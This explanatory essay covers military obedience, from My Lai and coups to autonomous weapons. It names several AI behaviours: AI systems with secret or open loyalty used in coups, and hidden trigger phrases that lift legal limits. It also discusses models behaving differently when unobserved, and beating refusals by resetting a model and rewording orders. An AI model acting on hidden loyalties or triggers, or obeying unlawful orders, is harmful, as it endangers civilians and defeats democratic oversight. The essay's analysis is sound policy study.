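An army that replaces unreliable soldiers with machines that never refuse an order gives more power to whoever commands the machines. They will carry out both lawful and criminal orders, whether the commander is an elected president, a lieutenant seeking revenge, or a general staging a coup.

At least three parties can control a military force. The immediate commander decides what a unit does today. The lawful government, meaning the officials, legislators and judges who hold power under the constitution, decides what commanders may order. In a democracy, the public chooses the government and can remove it. One party can gain control while another loses it. Suppose a president loses an election and orders troops to close the parliament. If they obey, the president keeps control of the army, but the legislature and the voters lose it. If they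 refuse, the president faces a mutiny and the constitution survives. Whether Feaver would call those soldiers shirkers depends on which civilians have the right to command them.

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company attacked the South Vietnamese village of My Lai, where it expected to find enemy fighters. Probasco and Jang (2025) recount in *Military AI* that the soldiers found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people. Lieutenant William Calley's platoon pushed villagers into an irrigation ditch, and he ordered his men to shoot them. Paul Meadlo cried as he obeyed. According to HistoryNet, James Dursi and the machine-gunner Robert Maples refused direct orders to join in. Time's *My Lai* describes a private who stopped firing his machine gun into a group of 20 people and refused to resume, so Calley took the gun and fired it himself.

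These refusals did not save the villagers, because other men kept shooting. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the killing from the air, achieved more. He landed several times, argued with the lieutenant, and went to fetch villagers from a bunker after telling his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the villagers. He also complained to his superiors, but the Army's first investigation was a whitewash. According to Time, the Army gave him a medal for rescuing children, apparently without establishing who the children had been hiding from.

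Disobedience helped prolong the My Lai massacre, though it is usually told as a story about too much obedience. The Army's later inquiry heard considerable testimony that orders to stop the killing went out two or three times that morning. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, one platoon, which had already killed at least 60 to 70 people, stopped promptly when it received such an order at about 9.20. Calley's platoon continued until perhaps 10.30. Perfectly obedient machines would have stopped at about 9.20, but they would also have fired every time Calley told them to, and none would have landed a helicopter between the troops and the villagers, as one pilot did.

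In 1971 a military jury rejected Calley's defence that he had been following orders and convicted him of murder. Linder's *The My Lai Massacre Trial* (2000) reports that nearly 80% of Americans disapproved of the verdict. Military law treated a soldier who refused an order as guilty until he proved at his court martial that the order was illegal, and this defence rarely succeeded, according to Time's *The Clamor Over Calley*.

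### How often soldiers refuse

Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops in June 2025. They report in Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) that only 9% said they would obey any order. Another 9% did not know and 2% would not comment. The remaining 80% recognised a duty to disobey some orders.

Far fewer said they would refuse to commit particular crimes. Between a third and a half, depending on the crime, would refuse to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city. When the first question was whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said yes, compared with 56% of troops who had first written about their duty to disobey unlawful orders. A reminder that shooting civilians breaks international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage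 points.

Troops risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would refuse, so these figures probably overstate how many would refuse openly in war. They may be a better guide to quiet refusal, which seldom appears in court records. Some troops said they would ask questions, create a diversion, go absent or become "violently ill".

Refusal can also spread. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that once some troops disobey, others more easily find the courage to do the same. She also found that refusal works best when people stand up for it openly. Stanley Milgram's experiments on civilians in the 1960s showed a similar effect. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed was the maximum electric shock. When two actors posing as participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers gave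 the maximum shock.

Whether refusal prevents a crime depends largely on how many people the crime requires. If a third of a 30-man platoon refuses to shoot unarmed villagers, the other 20 are more than enough to do it. But a ruler who needs 3,000 soldiers to hold down a capital city and has 10,000 will fail if 80% of them stay in barracks, because only 2,000 are left. Refusal is therefore a weak safeguard against a massacre in one village and a stronger one against large-scale repression or a seizure of power.

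### When troops stand aside

In February 1986 the Philippine defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos after a fraudulent election. Huge crowds gathered around their camps in Manila. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped in front of the crowds and did not fire. Helicopter crews ordered to attack the rebels landed and joined them instead. Marcos fled within days.

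In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. As the plotters lost control of their troops, the lawful government regained some of the control it had lost.

Rulers can sometimes work around a refusal. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it into Beijing against protesters. The leadership replaced him, and his army went in without him. Soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. A court martial later sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

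Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared resistance campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006 and found that the campaigns succeeded more often when members of the security forces defected. Some of this correlation may arise because soldiers have more reason to abandon a ruler who already seems about to fall.

Disobedience also helps mutineers and plotters. Some of the officers behind the Philippine revolt had been planning a coup, and several later tried to overthrow Corazon Aquino, the president they had helped bring to power. The Russian officers who did not act against Prigozhin's mutiny in 2023 helped him. A general willingness to disobey is as useful to a warlord as to a democrat, so the value of disobedience depends on which orders soldiers refuse.

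### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

In a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Heather Roff argued that authoritarian rulers would have strong reasons to acquire autonomous weapons for use at home. A ruler who relies on police and soldiers has to keep them content with money and status, and they may still turn against him. Weapons linked to facial recognition and to records of people's movements and online activity could watch and threaten a population without needing to be paid. They could also frighten the powerful supporters whose loyalty he would otherwise have to buy.

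One objection is that every ruler needs a large bureaucracy, whose members will want something in return. Roff accepts this but replies that every past system of oppression has relied on "fickle" humans, so history is a poor guide to a system that doesn't. She also concedes that people might eventually rise up against automated terror. Her argument is about incentives, and she offers no case of a ruler who has already replaced his police with machines. Machines would still need mechanics and programmers, who could go on strike.

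A reader of her article pointed out that a ruler could gain a lot without replacing everyone with robots. The remote operators of riot-control robots could be fewer than the police they replaced, and they could work unarmed in a few buildings, where digital records tracked everything they did and a small number of armed loyalists watched them. If robots cut the number of people needed to hold the capital from 3,000 to 300, a ruler with 10,000 troops would need the loyalty of only 3% of them instead of 30%. So the danger can grow gradually, well before any army is fully automated.

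Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Advanced AI could remove a plotter's need for many human accomplices in three ways:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or general orders AI systems that obey one person above the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody builds a hidden allegiance into systems that appear to serve the government and pass its tests.
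- **Exclusive access.** A small group, perhaps inside an AI company, has far better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

No such coup is known to have happened, and the first two routes require armed forces to hand over a great deal of work to AI. But armed forces could do this for ordinary military reasons, and someone could decide to attempt a coup only after the means existed.

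*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that would help them. It describes a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny, because an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to help, partly for fear of prison. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders SEAL Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. The threat of prison would not deter an AI version of the unit, because no court can meaningfully punish it.

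The best reply to these arguments is that obedient machines could also protect elected governments. Soldiers have attempted hundreds of coups since 1945, and a president whose predecessors were overthrown by their own officers might reasonably prefer drones. This benefit lasts only while the president respects the constitution. Relying on machines also gives plotters a reason to seize the command system, since whoever captured it would not have to persuade any troops to join them.

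### Sparing a lawful target

Refusal can be valuable even when nobody has given a criminal order. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose job was to pass on missile warnings, dismissed one that proved false. Ground radar had not confirmed the satellite warning, and investigators later traced it to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov thought that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would probably have reported an attack. Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch, but they would have had only minutes.

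Petrov departed from his instructions because he doubted the facts, and better sensors could have removed the need for his judgment. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend a kind of freedom that better sensors could not replace. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law of war as well as people do, or better. They still object to weapons that attack with no human in or on the loop, for these reasons:

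1. The law of war permits attacks on enemy fighters but never requires them.
2. A soldier can therefore spare a lawful target, whether out of pity or on a whim.
3. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target cannot do this, so once somebody launches it the outcome is fixed.
4. Human dignity depends partly on people's ability to shape their own lives, and on their belief that nobody has settled their fate in advance.

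Their main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because a man in that state seemed to him a fellow human being rather than a "Fascist". The political theorist Michael Walzer collected several such stories.

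Critics such as Heller answer appeals to compassion by pointing out that soldiers also feel anger and hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by valuing choice itself, whatever the motive. That makes the argument harder to refute but also harder to weigh against lives. In a hypothetical campaign, soldiers would kill 30 civilians by mistake and spare five enemy fighters, while drones would kill ten civilians and spare no fighters. Using soldiers would save five fighters but kill 20 more civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument.

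They also concede that engineers might build machines that imitate human restraint. This would weaken their argument, although the restraint would still be scripted, and they see few signs that states plan to build such machines. Commanders already have a simpler option, because they often set rules of engagement stricter than the law and could load the same rules into a drone. Whether autonomous weapons would use all the force the law allows therefore depends on how people program them, although nobody writing those rules would have anticipated a case like that of the trousers.

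Many weapons with human operators also leave little room for mercy. A gun crew firing at a position 20 km away never sees who is running from it. The argument is strongest for weapons that would replace soldiers who can see their targets.

Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend it to decision-support software, because an officer who receives a recommendation can still decline it. They think this formal ability is enough, even if automation bias makes officers unlikely to use it. They compare this to courts holding soldiers responsible for acts committed under heavy pressure. That seems too generous, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and a score, as one Israeli officer described, can formally spare the person but will not learn anything that might prompt mercy.

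### Machines that refuse

Engineers could try to build machines that refuse criminal orders, an approach O'Keefe and colleagues call law-following AI. Such an agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, even if ordered to. The idea is more practical now that language models can read statutes and reason about them. Lawyers used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make funding conditional on agencies showing that an agent follows the law before they use it.

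Some evidence suggests that models can recognise crude violations. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 requests designed to elicit breaches of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models, which are now several generations old, refused more than 90% of the requests, and the best refused over 98%. The article warns that these refusals are fragile and may not survive long conversations, deliberate manipulation or work with little supervision. The test also used openly unlawful requests, whereas a real commander who wanted to target civilians would more likely describe them as enemy fighters.

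Persistence could defeat even a high refusal rate. If a model refuses 98% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Repeated attempts to get a model to carry out an order are rarely independent, and a model that understood the order clearly might refuse every time. But a commander can restart a machine, erase its memory of the first request and reword the order, whereas a soldier who has refused an order remembers it and can tell others.

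Some developers, including FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, argue that closed military models should have "zero refusals" because today's models turn down many legitimate questions from soldiers who need quick answers. This is a real problem, since a medic who asks about blast injuries should get an answer. But answering a question is very different from carrying out an attack, so an army could remove refusals from a reference tool and keep them in any agent that controls weapons.

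Mistaken refusals would also be a serious problem for those agents. Suppose an army gives 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and its machines refuse 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Orders given | Orders refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 10 | about 10 |
| Lawful | 9,990 | about 100 |

More than 90% of the refusals would be mistakes. Some could get soldiers killed, and officers would soon demand an override. If the person who gave the order could also override the refusal, the machine would offer no protection against a determined criminal. It would be safer to give the override to somebody outside that person's chain of command and to report each use to the legislature.

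A machine that may refuse is also harder to command. Officers would have to plan for their drones refusing to take off, and an enemy could try to cause refusals by disguising its troops as civilians or feeding the drones false evidence that an order was illegal. Petrov's example suggests that some freedom to doubt is worth having, but a refusal could be fatal for a ship under missile attack.

### Who can remove the rule?

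A narrower rule may be easier to enforce than all of criminal and constitutional law. One proposal is to forbid machines to target their own country's people, but each version of such a rule leaves a gap.

| Rule | What it could prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Never target a citizen | Massacres of protesters | A camera cannot see citizenship, and foreigners get no protection |
| Never use weapons inside the country | Repression and most coups | The army may need the machines to repel an invasion |
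| Refuse orders that break core laws | A wide range of crimes at home and abroad | The law may be unclear, or a ruler may change it |
| Require a second authority for use at home | A coup by one person or office | The two may conspire, or one may be unreachable |

The first rule would not have protected the villagers of My Lai. A rule about location is simpler to build, since a drone can check a location much more reliably than a person's nationality. Legislators could suspend it if an enemy invaded. It would also interfere little with ordinary operations, because armies seldom need to fire on anyone at home within seconds, except in air defence, which the rule could exempt.

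These restrictions don't help if the ruler can remove them, and a defence ministry that can update every drone overnight can remove a restriction just as quickly. Engineers could make the software accept changes to its core rules only with digital keys from two of three bodies, such as the ministry, the legislature and a court. Like the rule that two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, this safeguard could fail if the key-holders share a loyalty or a fear. Ordinary repairs would need a separate, faster procedure, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used it to change the core rules.

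A hidden instruction could also override the rule without changing its visible text. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention a secret phrase that would make a model ignore its legal limits, and ask how anyone could be sure that a model behaves as well when unobserved as it does during an inspection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for secret loyalties. These audits should probably be done by separate teams that answer to different authorities, since an inspector who works for the president is less likely to find that a model is secretly loyal to the president.

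It is also not obvious who should write the rule, though a legislature seems the best choice, as it does for other basic limits on military AI. A supplier that wrote it would face the objection the Pentagon raised against Anthropic, that a company should not decide which operations go ahead. In the United States, a president might argue that Congress cannot build its own reading of the law into the president's forces, which is one of the questions O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say lawyers still have to settle.

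A machine could also do more than refuse. Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" that flies over soldiers during an assault and tells them when they are shooting at civilians. If they can ignore it, it acts as a coach. If it reports them to headquarters, they have less freedom. If it threatens to fire on them, as Hugh Thompson did, it becomes an enforcer. Probasco and Jang are right not to recommend giving drones that power, because a drone that mistook a firefight for a massacre could kill its own side's soldiers. Refusing and reporting are much safer because neither involves shooting anyone, even when the machine is mistaken.

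A ruler who could not remove the rule might still order new machines without it. Building them would take months or years and require help from engineers, factory workers and procurement officials, some of whom might refuse.
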